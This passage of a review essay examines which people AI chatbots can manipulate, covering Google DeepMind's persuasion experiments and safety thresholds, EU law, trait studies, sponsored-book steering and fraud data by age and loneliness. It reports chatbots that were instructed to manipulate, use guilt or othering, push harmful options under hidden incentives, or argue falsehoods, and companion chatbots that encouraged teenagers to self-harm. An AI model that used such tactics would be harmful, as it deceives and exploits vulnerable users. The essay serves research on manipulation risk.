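Manipulative replies were more than three times as common with the instructions, but none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two chatbot groups. Across all topics, the instructed chatbot was significantly more effective in 3 of 12 comparisons, which were changing sides on health and strengthening views on health and on finance. The researchers measured tactics only in policy, so the direct evidence that more manipulation brings no more success comes from that topic alone.

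Even there, the evidence doesn't rule out a moderate effect. About 3 percentage points more people changed sides with the chatbot instructed to manipulate than with the one that wasn't, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3 to 9 points. The two groups also differed in more than the tactics, because only the chatbot without manipulative instructions was told not to deceive.

After correcting a data-filtering error in the original version of their paper, Akbulut and colleagues also checked which tactics were associated with participants changing their minds. Participants were less likely to change their minds when the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it used othering or cast doubt on other people and institutions. These are correlations, and the chatbot chose its tactics in response to what participants wrote. If it appealed to guilt mainly when someone was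 already resisting, those appeals would look ineffective even if they worked.

The correlation for guilt would also be negative if guilt annoyed most people but worked very well on a few. Testing this would require choosing the tactic at random and knowing something about the participants beforehand.

### Differences between countries

For every topic and outcome, at least two of the three countries differed significantly. India differed from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 pairwise comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in 5 of 12. Indian participants were more willing to commit to an action or spend money in the policy and health experiments, even though fewer of them strengthened their views. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that a result from one country may not hold in another.

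This is a sound warning to developers who test in one country, but much weaker evidence about susceptibility to AI, because these comparisons pool the people who talked with Gemini and the people who read the cards. They show that participants in some countries changed their answers more often, whatever they had read. Suppose 20% of people in country A change sides after reading cards and 40% after talking with the chatbot, while in country B the figures are 40% and 60%. If both countries have the same proportion of card readers, the pooled share is 20 percentage points higher in country B. Yet the chatbot adds 20 points over the cards in both countries, so country does not moderate that difference.

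The experiments also differed between countries. Indian participants considered farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the legal status of gig workers, while British participants considered private school taxes, high-speed rail and facial recognition. The bonus was ₹180 in India and £3 in the UK, and giving up part of it may have meant different things to participants in each country.

Even if better comparisons showed that the chatbot had a larger effect in India, testers couldn't infer which people to recruit. Participants in the two countries may differ in age, income, first language, experience with chatbots and how often they take surveys, and any of these could explain the result. A pattern between countries can even reverse within them. For example, the country with older participants might show the larger effect even though, within each country, older people were harder to influence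 than younger ones.

### What the researchers recorded about individuals

Akbulut and colleagues collected some information about individual traits after the experiment. They asked participants about their familiarity with AI and their attitudes towards it. Those in the finance experiments were also asked about their appetite for risk and took a three-question test of financial literacy, and those in the health experiments said how much they thought about their health. The researchers published the effects by topic and country, but not by age or any of these scores. The questionnaires did not cover loneliness or need for cognition.

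Breaking the results down by financial literacy would be an obvious next step, but participants took the literacy test after talking to Gemini or reading the cards, which could have affected their scores. One question asks whether a single company's shares are usually safer than a fund that holds many. Anyone who had just heard the case for the safe fund had probably been told the answer. A low score could therefore mean that the participant knew little to begin with or that the chatbot had argued for the risky fund. Testers who want to use a trait as a moderator should measure it before the conversation, ideally on another day.

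The study included 10,101 people, but it was designed to compare topics and countries, so researchers could also easily miss a trait that made a substantial difference. In finance, 502 people started out opposed to the instructed chatbot and 435 started out opposed to the cards. The chatbot's whole effect was 30 percentage points. If researchers split these people into a more and a less literate half, the effect would have to differ between the halves by roughly 18 points for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

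King says Google DeepMind is exploring how to test ethically in situations where users might be more susceptible, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs. These tests would vary the subject of the conversation and could use the same general sample as before.

### Tests before a model's release

Google has tested its models' influence on people for several years. Its technical report *Gemini* (2023) mentions one-to-one conversations in which earlier Gemini models sometimes deceived or influenced participants, with mixed results overall. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. A model that reaches this level could pose a risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions.

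Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its manipulation threshold as the ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, where severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. The company calls the threshold exploratory. The framework does not specify how many people a model would have to influence or who should take part in the tests. A model that moderately changed nearly everyone's beliefs and behavior would seem to fit the word "systematically". It is less clear whether a model that severely harmed a small minority of its users and left the rest unaffected would qualify.

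The test that informed the release of Gemini 3 Pro was much smaller than the nine experiments. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), it involved 610 people in the UK, recruited through the online panel Prolific. Of these, 421 talked with a chatbot that was told to persuade them and given manipulative tactics it could use, and 189 read cards instead. The report mentions no selection by age or any other trait. Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the cards on most measures. It used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly more or less effective. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level and was not close to the lower, early-warning threshold.

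A trial of this size provides little information about small groups. If 2% of the population were highly susceptible, only about eight of the 421 people who talked with a chatbot would belong to that group. The comparison with the earlier model is also imprecise. If around half of participants changed their minds, that share would have to differ between models by nearly 10 percentage points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even with 421 people for each model. Successive models could each be slightly more manipulative than the last without any single comparison detecting it, which is a reason to keep comparing new models with the same earlier model.

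Google has continued to include manipulation in its safety testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, has a section of about 15 pages on manipulation, including a part on testing by outside organisations.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation as one of three dangerous capabilities the company assesses, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI included persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework in 2023. For GPT-4o, it measured how AI-generated audio affected the party preferences of more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race. Limiting the study to those states presumably reduced the harm to real elections, but it did not select for susceptible people. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it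 would deal with the risk in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products in political campaigns.

Anthropic published a study in 2024 in which people rated their agreement with a claim before and after reading an argument for it. Arguments by Anthropic's best model at the time were about as persuasive as those written by people. But in the October 2024 version of its safety policy, the company said that persuasion was not yet well enough understood to include in its commitments. None of these tests was designed to find out which people are easiest to influence.

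### Legal protection for vulnerable people

European law already treats some people as easier to exploit than others. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, whoever the target is. It also bans systems that exploit a person's or group's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A company can break either ban without meaning to, because it is enough for the system to have the effect of distorting behaviour.

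The EU AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities clearly covers age, but not the other traits that researchers most often suspect of raising susceptibility to chatbots, such as need for cognition. The ban also covers people in a specific social or economic situation, but the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 say that loneliness does not count as one, because anyone may experience it. Exploiting loneliness could still fall under the Act's separate ban on manipulative techniques. If a companion chatbot kept lonely people paying by making them feel guilty for leaving, it would therefore be easier to challenge under the ban on manipulative techniques than under the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities.

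Article 5 does not require developers to test on vulnerable people, but a result from a general sample would be weak evidence in a dispute about them. If a regulator alleged that a chatbot was distorting the decisions of people over 75, the developer could not rebut the allegation with an average from a panel that included hardly anyone of that age.

The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring tests. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to assess their most advanced models for four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code describes this as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, and it mentions personalised targeting and exploitation based on protected characteristics. It allows many methods,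 including studies with human participants, simulations and attempts by testers to make the model behave badly, so a developer could comply without recruiting anyone specifically because they are old, lonely or easily persuaded.

Consumer law deals more directly with whether to judge a practice by its effect on an average or a vulnerable person. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, courts normally ask how a sales practice would affect the average consumer, whom the directive describes as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Judges apply this standard using their own judgement, and it need not match the mean of any sample. They instead consider the average member of a particular group if the practice is likely to distort only that group's behaviour, the group is clearly identifiable and particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity,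 and the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee the effect.

The directive applies to selling, so it would cover a chatbot that talks customers into a subscription but not one that talks voters out of an opinion. Its term "credulity" is the closest any of these rules come to susceptibility. The requirement of foreseeability gives companies a reason not to test, because a developer whose own test shows that older customers give in more often would struggle to claim later that it could not have known. Not testing may not protect a company either, since the standard is what it could reasonably be expected to foresee.

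Using the average member of a group can also hide harm to a minority within it, just as using the average consumer can. Suppose a sales chatbot has no effect on 95% of people over 75 but persuades the other 5% to hand over their savings. The average member of that group would come to no harm, so the directive's special protection does little for the 5% unless they have something in common that a company could identify in advance. The AI Act also protects individuals, but someone would still have to show that the person harmed had a vulnerability the Act recognises and that the chatbot exploited it.

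## Experiments that recorded which people AI influenced

Companies can protect their most easily influenced customers, and testers can recruit such people, only if those people share a trait that a questionnaire can detect. Since 2025, several research teams have measured participants' traits and then had them talk with language models. The teams disagree, most sharply about need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. Few of their experiments can distinguish people whom AI influenced from people who would have changed their answers anyway.

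### Four weekly conversations in Italy

In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italian adults talk with a language model once a week for four weeks. Each participant discussed the same topic throughout, either climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. Participants were randomly assigned to talk with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek V3 or a small Mistral model. They began by writing at least 50 words about their own position, and the conversation then ran for ten rounds. For the first three rounds, the interface suggested ways to challenge the model, such as asking whether it was sure.

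Before each conversation, participants answered questionnaires about their personality, need for cognition and trust in language models. Afterwards they rated how strongly they held their original arguments, how much the conversation had changed their opinion and how human the model had seemed. They also divided an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity.

Trust in language models best predicted how much people reported changing their opinions. Agreeable people, extraverts and people high in need for cognition also reported more change. In Nai and colleagues' study of written counterarguments, extraverts were also easier to persuade, but agreeable people were harder to persuade.

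Carrillo and colleagues fitted a regression that gives each participant a personal baseline, because some people consistently give higher ratings than others. For reported opinion change, the measured features explained 17% of the variation (marginal R² = 0.17), and the features and personal baselines together explained 55% (conditional R² = 0.55). The gap of 38 percentage points reflects stable differences between people that the measured features do not account for. The remaining 45% is mostly variation in the same person's answers from week to week.

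| Outcome | Measured features | Other stable differences between people | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction in original arguments | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| Reported opinion change | 17% | 38% | 45% |
| How human the model seemed | 21% | 43% | 36% |
| Money kept from the charity | 6% | 38% | 57% |

The measured features include people's traits as well as the topic, the model and the emotional tone of the conversation. Even if traits accounted for the whole 17%, they would explain less than a third of the stable differences between people (17 out of 55). These questionnaires did not capture most of what made some participants report more change than others week after week.

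Some of the difference between people may be susceptibility, but some is probably the way they use a slider. If one person drags every slider to about 70 and another never goes above 20, their ratings will differ widely and consistently even if neither has changed their mind.

The researchers also trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that can model curved relationships and combinations of traits that a simple regression would miss. It did better, with an R² of 0.34, but its predictions were still typically off by about 25 points on a 100-point scale. The R² may also be too high. If one person's four conversations were split between the training and test data, the model could have used age, household size and questionnaire scores to identify that person. Anyone choosing participants for a new test has to predict the responses of people who weren't in the training data, which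 is harder.

The claim in the paper's title is true only if the models changed the minds of susceptible people and left everyone else's unchanged. Checking this requires a comparison group that thought or wrote about the same topics for four weeks without an AI, and the study describes no such group. A correlation between trust and opinion change is not enough, because trust would also predict opinion change if the models had persuaded everybody but moved distrustful people 3 points and trusting people 6.

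The outcome is also self-reported, and someone who trusts chatbots may be more willing to say that one changed her mind, whether or not it did. Participants' conviction in their original arguments mostly changed little, and Carrillo and colleagues advise reading the opinion-change rating as a subjective sense of having been influenced. Participants answered the trust questionnaire before every conversation, so later trust scores may partly reflect how earlier conversations went.

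The researchers invited 2,545 adults, chosen to represent Italians aged 18 to 69, but only 814 completed all four conversations. People who dislike chatbots had good reason to decline or drop out. Those who finished anyway may be unusually conscientious, so trust in AI could be correlated with conscientiousness among the finishers even if the two are unrelated among Italians in general.

The data support a narrower claim than the one in the title. Among Italians willing to spend four sessions with a chatbot, those who trust language models more are more likely to say that a model changed their mind.

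### Puzzles with a right answer

Researchers can rely less on self-report when they can observe people changing their answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave American undergraduates 30 two-option puzzles, such as which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward. Each student then discussed five of the puzzles with GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, right or wrong, and allowed it to make things up. They counted a student as persuaded if the student disagreed with the model's assigned answer before the conversation and chose it afterwards.

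The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, ended with a puzzle the student had been unsure about. When students got no feedback on their answers, a model that had just argued for four wrong answers persuaded 89%, and one that had just argued for four right answers persuaded 90%. The third experiment, with 420 students, ended with the puzzle each student had been most confidently right about. The model persuaded 42% of them to abandon the correct answer, compared with 17% for a one-line hint naming the wrong answer.

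Students in these three experiments filled in the Susceptibility to Persuasion II scale after the conversations. Modic and colleagues had tested this questionnaire against people's memories of scams. Within single experiments, scores were weakly and inconsistently related to persuasion. When Jones and colleagues pooled the data from all three, students who scored one standard deviation higher were 3.9 percentage points more likely to be persuaded.

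Need for cognition accounted for most of this. Students one standard deviation higher on that subscale were 3.9 points less likely to be persuaded, so it predicted persuasion as well as the whole questionnaire did. After a correction for testing ten subscales, its association with changes in confidence was significant (p = 0.009), while its association with switching answers narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.054). No other subscale was significant after the correction.

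These are small differences. If 70% of students gave in on average, about 77% of those in the top tenth of susceptibility scores would do so. For a single yes-or-no answer, 3.9 points per standard deviation corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.09, compared with the 0.25 that Modic and colleagues found for how believable people had considered scams. A single answer is a noisy measure of how persuadable someone is, so the true relationship is probably stronger than 0.09. But features of the situation made far more difference:

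| Comparison | Difference in share persuaded |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation higher on the susceptibility scale | +3.9 points |
| One standard deviation higher in need for cognition | −3.9 points |
| 90% confident in a correct answer, rather than 50% | −22 points |
| Conversation, rather than a one-line hint | +25 points |
| Told that the model had been wrong four times, rather than not told | −27 points |

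The comparison is rough because the rows come from different subsets of the conversations. The effect of confidence is also partly mechanical, since someone who is 90% sure has further to move before she switches sides. Even so, two students would have to differ by more than five standard deviations in need for cognition to match the gap in likelihood of switching between a student who is 50% sure and one who is 90% sure. Visser and Krosnick's work on age had already suggested that certainty about a topic might matter more than fixed characteristics.

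Students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more of the puzzles correctly, but they were no harder to persuade.

The questionnaire came last, as did the financial literacy test in Google DeepMind's experiments, so the conversations may have affected the scores. A student who has just learned that a chatbot talked her into several wrong answers may be less likely to say she enjoys hard thinking.

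A fourth experiment, with 386 adults recruited online (average age 37), compared GPT-5 with human persuaders. People settled on the persuader's assigned answer 83% of the time with GPT-5 and 65% of the time with humans. This experiment did not include the susceptibility questionnaire, so the results on traits come only from students with an average age of about 21.

### Why the studies disagree about need for cognition

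People high in need for cognition reported more opinion change in Italy and gave in less often in the American experiments. Both results could be right, because under the elaboration likelihood model, people who enjoy thinking respond more to strong arguments and less to weak ones. A language model discussing climate change with someone who is free to question it will mostly have decent arguments, but GPT-4.5 often had to defend a falsehood. Language models made false statements in 94% of conversations when they argued for wrong answers, compared with 7% when they argued for right ones.

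If this explanation is correct, need for cognition should have protected the students only against wrong answers, and might even have made them easier to persuade of right ones. Jones and colleagues adjusted for whether the model was arguing for the right answer, but they report a single estimate for right and wrong answers combined. They published their data, so anyone could estimate the effect separately for each.

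The studies also measured different outcomes. A reflective person may report more opinion change than someone whose views moved just as far, because she notices small shifts that the other person overlooks. In the puzzle experiments, participants had to pick one of two answers, so noticing a slight doubt would not have counted as persuasion.

The opposite findings could also come from the wording of the questionnaires. Some people tend to agree with whatever is put in front of them, a habit that has little to do with thinking. In the American version, the items on need for cognition describe a dislike of thinking, such as preferring tasks that require little thought. People with this habit would agree with these items, and so score low on need for cognition, and then agree with the chatbot. If most of the Italian items instead described enjoying thought, the same habit would produce high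 scores for need for cognition and high ratings for opinion change.

The samples also differ, with students in one and adults up to age 69 in the other. Given so many differences, it would be premature to recruit people low in need for cognition on the assumption that they are more vulnerable. An experiment could settle much of this by measuring need for cognition a week beforehand, with items worded in both directions, and then randomly assigning the chatbot to use sound or unsound arguments.

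### Hidden incentives and self-esteem

Unlike the Italian study, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) included a comparison with a neutral chatbot. The researchers asked 233 people to imagine themselves in three situations, involving either purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated all four options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

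The neutral version of the chatbot tried to help. A second version had a hidden incentive to promote a particular harmful option, and a third had the same incentive plus a list of psychological tactics. In the purchasing situations, 28% of decisions shifted towards harm with the neutral chatbot, compared with 61% with the hidden incentive and 60% with the added tactics. For emotional problems, the figures were 13%, 42% and 42%. As in Akbulut and colleagues' policy experiments, explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics had little additional effect.

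The researchers had measured many traits beforehand, including age, personality, self-esteem, social support and trust in AI. They scored each decision as −1 for a harmful shift, 0 for no change and +1 for a beneficial shift, and tested which traits predicted the score. In the purchasing situations, people with lower self-esteem made decisions that scored lower. A ten-point difference on the self-esteem scale was associated with a difference of 0.2 in the score (0.02 per point), while a manipulative chatbot lowered the score by about 0.6. In the emotional situations, people who felt more bound by social norms and reciprocity made decisions that scored higher.

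Neither result shows that a trait moderated the effect of manipulation. The analysis pooled all three chatbots, so people with low self-esteem may have done equally badly with the neutral one. The study also had only about 39 people per chatbot in each type of situation, which gave the researchers little chance of detecting whether manipulation affected people with low self-esteem more than others.

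The number of tests also weakens the evidence. Excluding the chatbot conditions, the published table contains 27 coefficients for each type of situation, 54 in total. If no trait mattered, we would expect two or three of them to be significant at the 5% level by chance, and two were. Sabour and colleagues also discuss several results that missed this threshold, including those for trust in AI and unemployment in the purchasing situations, and the evidence for these is even weaker.

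Social support, the closest thing in this study to a measure of loneliness, had no significant association with the outcome in either setting, and its coefficients had opposite signs. But the researchers excluded anyone with a current physical or mental illness to protect them from distress, which was reasonable but probably removed some of the people with the least support.

Age had no detectable association with the outcome either. In the Italian study, older people held more firmly to their original arguments and found the models more human, but age was not among the leading predictors of opinion change. The study used a random forest, which can detect a U-shaped relationship as easily as a linear one, so this is some evidence against a strong U-shaped relationship between age and opinion change from 18 to 69, but not for people in their seventies and eighties. Sabour and colleagues' participants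 averaged about 31, so the late-life rise in susceptibility that Visser and Krosnick found remains largely untested for AI.

### Fifteen minutes of training

Susceptibility may also be easier to change than the word "trait" suggests. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 274 American adults either to watch a video about the history of AI or to complete an interactive tutorial of about 15 minutes. In the tutorial, participants played a language model in training by predicting the next word, imitating sample answers and choosing between responses to earn a reward. They also saw how a model can learn to use emotional appeals.

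Participants then talked to a chatbot that asked them to donate to a children's charity, pressed them for money without naming a cause, or recommended hotels while favouring certain ones. The tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42% (an odds ratio of 0.58, p = 0.045). In the second scenario, where 32% of the control group agreed to pay, this reduction would lower the share to about 22%. The 95% confidence interval, from 0.35 to 0.96, is consistent with anything from a large effect to almost none. Participants knew that they would not lose real money.

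The tutorial raised people's scores on a questionnaire about AI literacy, but neither those scores nor trust in AI predicted who was persuaded. In the main analysis, each extra point of trust was associated with 12% higher odds of being persuaded, with a confidence interval from 10% lower to 39% higher. Trust may still have a real effect, but it seems to be a much weaker predictor here than in Italy, perhaps because Fan and colleagues recorded people's decisions, while Carrillo and colleagues asked people how much they had been influenced.

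One baseline measure, self-reported experience with persuasion, did predict who was persuaded. Each extra point was associated with 26% higher odds of being persuaded. The study included this measure only as a control variable, so the result needs to be replicated. If it is, asking people about their history with persuasion might predict susceptibility better than asking about their personality.

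People became more resistant to the charity appeal as well as to the pressure for money, so the tutorial seems to have made them warier in general. Susceptibility scores used to select participants may therefore go out of date quickly. Fifteen minutes of instruction apparently changed how people responded, and months of using chatbots or reading about scams might do the same.

### Loneliness and longer relationships

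None of these experiments used a loneliness questionnaire. In the largest relevant trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

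People who were more prone to becoming attached to others tended to be lonelier at the end of the trial, and those who trusted the chatbot more tended to be more dependent on it. Heavier users were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond a daily minimum, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of resulting from it. Trust and dependence could also have grown together. Every group used the chatbot, so the trial cannot show how lonely these people would have been without it.

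No one instructed ChatGPT to change participants' beliefs, so the trial did not test their susceptibility to manipulation. It is still relevant to exposure to manipulation, because the more dependent users also spent more time with the chatbot.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2026), a study of simulated romance scams by Gilad Gressel and colleagues, came closer. Participants exchanged messages for a week with human operators and with a language model, without knowing which was which. They trusted the language model more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human operators. The study was too small to sort participants by loneliness or age, but it suggests that a week of friendly messages can produce compliance in volunteers who were not selected for loneliness.

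### Personalised messages as indirect evidence

Researchers have also tested whether persuasion works better when an AI system tailors its message to the recipient. If it does, people must differ in what persuades them. The reverse does not follow, because people can differ greatly in how easily they are persuaded without tailoring making any difference. In this invented example, half the audience is lonely, and the figures are points of opinion change:

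| | Lonely: message A | Lonely: message B | Others: message A | Others: message B | Average with one message for all | Average with tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness changes how far people move | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Loneliness changes which message works | 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

In the first row, lonely people are five times as susceptible as others, but tailoring has no benefit because both messages work equally well on them. In that case, a stress test should include lonely people, but an experiment on personalisation would not show this.

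In an early test of tailoring, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Sandra Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT write messages to suit people's personality, political ideology or moral values. Across studies with 1,788 participants in total, matched messages were more influential than unmatched ones. Some of the outcomes were people's own ratings of how persuasive a message was, which can differ from how much it influences them.

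In a much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in the UK. Giving a model personal information about its conversation partner added less than one percentage point to its persuasive effect. Training models specifically to persuade increased their effect by up to 51%, and changing their instructions increased it by up to 27%.

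The comparison may understate how much tailoring matters in conversation. A chatbot without a profile can still respond to whatever a person writes, so both groups received some tailoring and one received slightly more. A printed advertisement cannot adapt to its reader, which may partly explain why the earlier study found a clearer benefit.

Carrillo and colleagues cite a larger figure, from an experiment in which 820 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had basic demographic information about its opponent, the odds of opinion change were 81.7% higher than with human debaters. Because this figure compares a personalised AI with humans, it combines the effect of tailoring with the effects of all other differences between GPT-4 and an ordinary debater.

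Personalisation can also use what people reveal as they talk. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. With an ordinary search engine that listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot that displayed them first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade, 61.2% did.

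Chatbots with this instruction often linked sponsored books to the shopper's own tastes. When they did this more for sponsored books than for others, the chance that the shopper chose a sponsored book was 11.8 points higher. The difference was larger when chatbots added warnings about other books (20.9 points) or described them flatly (18.9 points). The chatbots chose these tactics themselves, so the figures are correlations. For example, a shopper who chats at length about what she enjoys gives the chatbot more tastes to link books to, and she may already be more open to advice.

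Each shopper either picked a sponsored book or did not, so the 34-point gap between the persuasive and neutral chatbots means that persuasion changed the choice of at least 34% of people. By the same reasoning, the chatbot with a hidden incentive in Sabour and colleagues' study changed at least a third of purchasing decisions. A highly susceptible 2% of people could not produce effects this large, which a general sample was enough to detect.

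Both experiments involved low stakes. An unfamiliar novel costs a few dollars at most, and the purchases in Sabour and colleagues' experiment were imaginary. People may differ much more in how far a chatbot influences them when their savings are at stake. The 39% of book buyers who did not choose a sponsored title may have been unusually sceptical, or they may have had a particular book in mind.

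## Surveys, fraud data and chatbot records on age and loneliness

Researchers cannot put people's savings at risk in an experiment, but official statistics record real losses to fraud by age. These losses depend on exposure and wealth as well as susceptibility. Surveys of chatbot users and chat logs have a similar weakness, and are more useful for finding out who is exposed to AI influence and how many people show signs of distress or dependence.

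### Fraud losses by age

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, collects fraud reports from the public. Its *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) shows that losses reported by people aged 60 and over rose from about $600 million in 2020 to $2.4 billion in 2024. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026) puts the 2025 figure at $3 billion. Many victims never report the fraud, and the FTC's estimates of the true cost in 2025 range from a little over $13 billion to $119.5 billion, depending on the method.

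Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026) reports that 6,769 people, or 6% of older victims, lost at least $100,000 each and together accounted for 70% of the total. They lost about $310,000 each on average, compared with about $8,500 for the other victims. Averaged over the roughly 80 million Americans of that age, $3 billion is less than $40 a person.

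Older people who report fraud are less likely than younger people to have lost money, but those who do lose money typically lose more. Shimpi's *Younger Illinoisans get scammed more often* charts the FTC's 2025 data for Illinois. Of the people aged 19 and under who reported a fraud, 41.5% had lost money, with a median loss of $129. Of those aged 80 and over, 16.0% had lost money, with a median loss of $1,500. National figures show the same pattern. Advertising Law Updates' *FTC Says Protecting Older Americans is One of Its "Top Priorities"* notes that older adults were the least likely to report losing money in 2018. In 2024, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people, victims in their seventies reported a median loss of $1,000, compared with about $417 for victims in their twenties. Wealth probably explains much of this gap, since Americans aged 62 to 80 hold about half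 of the country's wealth.

The Illinois percentages are shares of the people who filed a report, so they don't show that teenagers are easier to fool. Suppose the same scam email reaches 1,000 young people and 1,000 old people, 20 in each group lose money, and 10 of those 20 report it. If 15 young people who recognized the scam also report it, 10 of 25 reports (40%) involve a loss. If 52 old people who recognized the scam report it, the share is 10 of 62 (16%). The two groups are equally susceptible, and the percentages differ only because more of the old people who recognized the scam reported it.

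Dividing by population avoids this problem. By that measure, adults under 60 were 34% more likely than older adults to report losing money to fraud in 2021, according to the FTC's *Who experiences scams?* (2022). But this comparison depends on which scams reach each group and who reports a loss, and both can change quickly. Among people who reported a fraud, the share who had lost money rose from 27% in 2023 to 38% in 2024, although the FTC received about as many reports in both years. Americans are unlikely to have become that much more susceptible in a year, so the scams or the reporting habits probably changed.

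### Phishing tests and cognitive decline

In a simulated phishing study, researchers send participants harmless fake emails and record who clicks on the link. Everyone gets the same number of emails, so differences in clicking come closer to measuring susceptibility than fraud reports do.

In *Susceptibility to Spear-Phishing Emails* (2019), Tian Lin and colleagues sent such emails to 100 people aged 18 to 37 and 58 people aged 62 to 89 for three weeks. About 43% clicked at least once, and older women were the most susceptible group. Younger participants clicked less over the three weeks, but older participants did not improve. Because the study included no one in their forties or fifties, it could not detect the U shape that Visser and Krosnick found, in which susceptibility is lowest in middle age. It also measured only clicks on links, a much smaller step than handing over money.

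In 2025 the researcher Fred Heiding worked with the news agency Reuters to test phishing emails written by commercial chatbots on 108 older volunteers. About 11% clicked. With so few people, the true rate for similar volunteers could be anywhere from about 6% to 18%. The test included no younger people and no emails written by humans, so it cannot show that older people are more susceptible or that AI writes better phishing emails. In an earlier experiment, Heiding and colleagues divided 101 participants, not selected for age, into four groups, and 54% of the group that received fully AI-written emails clicked. Those emails drew on personal information about each recipient, so the higher click rate doesn't show that older people are more resistant.

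In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (2023), Lei Yu and colleagues posed as a fictitious government agency and contacted 644 people, with an average age of about 85, by mail, email and phone. About two-thirds did not engage, 15% engaged but were sceptical, and 16% engaged without apparent scepticism. The study had no younger comparison group, but it measured behaviour in a situation that participants took to be real, which chatbot experiments rarely do.

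Cognitive decline may explain part of the apparent effect of age. Patricia Boyle and colleagues (2019) gave 935 older people without dementia a questionnaire about scams, with items such as whether they listen to telemarketers, and followed them for about six years. People with lower scam awareness were more likely to develop Alzheimer's dementia. Poor judgement about scams may therefore be an early sign of cognitive decline. In a further analysis of the three-week phishing study, Natalie Ebner and colleagues (2020) found that among participants aged 75 and over, those with poorer short-term memory clicked more often.

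Most old people have no cognitive impairment. Jennifer Manly and colleagues (2022) estimated that about 10% of Americans aged 65 and over have dementia and another 22% have mild cognitive impairment. A test that recruited healthy, computer-literate 70-year-olds from an online panel would meet an age quota but miss most of the people these studies give reason to worry about.

### Minors

There is much less evidence about minors. An American Psychological Association task force concluded in 2004 that children under about eight do not understand that advertising is trying to persuade them. Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues repeated Asch's line-judging experiment with small robots in place of the actors (*Children conform, adults resist*, 2018). Adults did not go along with the robots' wrong answers, but children aged seven to nine often did. Of the wrong answers the children gave with the robots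 present, 74% matched the robots'. The study had only 43 children, and teenagers may respond differently.

The evidence on teenagers is better for their exposure to AI companions than for their susceptibility to influence. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a nationally representative survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion and more than half used one at least a few times a month. News reports and lawsuits describe companion chatbots that encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. These accounts show that severe harm can happen, but not how often it happens or whether teenagers are more susceptible than adults. None of the experiments with AI systems described so far included anyone under 18, and neither did the main studies of companion users.

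### Loneliness and fraud

Lonely people report being defrauded more often, at least in old age. Peter Lichtenberg and colleagues (2013) analyzed data on about 4,400 people from the Health and Retirement Study, which repeatedly interviews a large sample of older Americans. Overall, 4.5% had been defrauded in the previous five years. The figure was 14% among those who were most depressed and whose social needs were least satisfied, compared with 4.1% among everyone else.

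Depression measured in 2002 predicted fraud reported in 2008, so the fraud is unlikely to have caused the depression. But the researchers measured social needs and fraud at the same time, in 2008, so the link between isolation and fraud could run in either direction. Someone who has lost savings to a caller posing as a friend may well feel that she has no one to rely on.

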